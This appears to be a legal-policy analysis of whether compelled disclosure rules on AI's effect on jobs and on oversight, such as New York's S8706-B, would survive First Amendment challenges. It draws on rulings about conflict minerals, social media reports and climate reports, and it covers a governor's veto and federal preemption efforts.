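The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. Courts apply tests of different strictness, and the choice of test often decides the case. The most lenient comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that lets a government require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising. A Harvard Law Review note, *National Ass’n of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2016), describes the general rule for other commercial speech, which is that a requirement must directly advance a substantial government interest without going further than necessary. For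 noncommercial speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

The Dodd-Frank Act made companies investigate whether conflict minerals (gold, tin, tantalum or tungsten) in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of Congo. Under the SEC's rule, some companies had to describe their products as not "found to be DRC conflict free". A manufacturers' association sued, and in *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v SEC, et al* (2015), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that requiring this description violated the First Amendment.

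The majority held that the lenient test applies only to advertising, and that the rule also failed the stricter test for commercial speech. The judges accepted the rule's humanitarian aim but thought the SEC had offered little evidence that the reports would achieve it. They also noted that the SEC had called the rule's benefits "quite different" from the investor protection its rules usually provide. The dissenting judge thought companies routinely have to disclose such facts. The ruling struck down only the phrase and left the rule's other requirements in place, according to a law firm's summary, Beveridge & Diamond's *DC Circuit Reaffirms that Disclosure Requirement Violates First Amendment*.

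California lost a similar case over social media. A 2022 law made large platforms report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each. A trial judge thought these reports were factual and uncontroversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed and applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies reveal their opinions on contentious issues. The blocked provisions included the counts of posts. A report of counts isn't neutral if the company has to make a contested judgement about what to count.

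The court didn't decide whether California could make platforms describe how their automated systems work and when a person reviews the results, and sent the question back to the trial court. That requirement is the closest parallel to a report on AI oversight.

A ruling on November 9, 2026 is more encouraging for AI reporting. Business groups had sued over two California climate laws, saying they would impose massive costs, according to Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court let the state require companies to disclose their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court applied the middle test and accepted that investors needed accurate data. But it found that the state probably couldn't require reports on emissions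 by suppliers and customers, which companies would often have to estimate, or on climate risks, which depend on predictions and subjective judgements. The findings are preliminary, and the trial court could still block the whole emissions law if it decides that the parts can't stand separately.

The table shows which AI requirements most resemble the ones the courts have considered.

| AI requirement | Closest precedent | What the court did |
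|---|---|---|
| Headcounts, dismissals and reviewers' hours | A company's own emissions | Let the requirement stand for now |
| How contractors' software replaced former staff | Suppliers' emissions | Found it probably unconstitutional |
| Predictions of harm from AI | Climate risk reports | Found it probably unconstitutional |
| A notice headed "technology displacement" | The conflict minerals phrase | Struck it down |
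| Jobs lost "in part" to AI | Posts counted as hate speech | Found it probably unconstitutional |

These comparisons are inexact. A court might well see the reasons for a company's layoffs as facts about its own business, unlike its opinion of what counts as hate speech. Under California's SB 951, an employer uses the "technology displacement" heading only after deciding that technology was a substantial cause. The conflict minerals ruling also doesn't bind California's courts. Still, an employer would have a better case against having to say that AI displaced 40 people than against having to report that customer service lost 75 jobs.

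The supplier ruling complicates reports that cover contractors, but without that coverage companies could hide job losses by outsourcing. A company has records of how many contract workers it pays for, just as it has records of the energy it buys, but a contractor's use of chatbots is more like a supplier's emissions. A state could avoid the problem by requiring contractors to report their own staff and software.

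Requiring firms to report counts isn't automatically safe from legal challenge either. The D.C. Circuit stressed that, under an earlier Supreme Court opinion, the right not to speak covers "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid". A state would therefore need evidence that its reports achieve something, such as the British pay study.

A rule's purpose affects how courts treat it, too. The SEC's Item 105 also requires companies to predict risks, but it serves investors, and the D.C. Circuit contrasted the conflict minerals rule with disclosure for investors. Requirements to assess risk for other purposes have fared worse in court. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online platforms to write reports on risks to children, according to AEI, a think tank.

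The law remains unsettled. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argued that the Supreme Court was increasingly signalling that all compelled corporate speech should count as commercial, which would extend the lenient test to many more cases. If the Court adopts that view, states could require firms to report much more than counts.

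### The governor's veto

In November, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings, partly for constitutional reasons. The bill had passed almost unanimously, but trade groups whose members include OpenAI and Meta warned her that it might be unconstitutional. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", which would have applied even to artistic work that nobody expects to be accurate.

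S8706-B is easier to defend because it wouldn't require companies to show their customers a government message. But it applies one form to every use of AI at companies of very different sizes, so the governor could make the same practical objection. She could also sign it and agree on changes with the legislature. In June, Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggested that such a deal might delay the first deadline, March 1, 2027. The deal could also limit the report to jobs in New York. Employers would then have less reason to argue that the state is regulating business elsewhere, one of the grounds on which the federal government has said it will challenge state AI laws.

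### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Business Council's remaining objection is that Congress will soon override state AI laws, so companies would pay to comply with a rule that won't last. Nothing had overridden those laws by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order in December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that may unconstitutionally make AI developers or deployers "disclose or report information". An employer that uses AI is a deployer, so the department could list S8706-B, and New York could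 lose some federal broadband money. But the order didn't itself change any state's law (Proskauer, *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*).

The courts have not settled how far the administration can go in overriding state AI laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, so a lawsuit can change a state's law without a ruling. The Justice Department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited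 too long to sue, and xAI has appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

Congress is more likely than the courts to settle the question, and its leading bill would override less state law than an earlier draft. The House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The later FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would preserve state rules for deployers and users. In November Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed that stronger state laws should survive even in those areas, and Democrats will control the House from January.

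On this wording, a requirement that employers report jobs and oversight staff would survive. It is less clear how the wording applies to companies that both develop and use AI, such as a bank that adapts a model to make its own lending decisions. If courts counted that bank as a developer, it could argue that New York's questions about risk reduction no longer applied to it.
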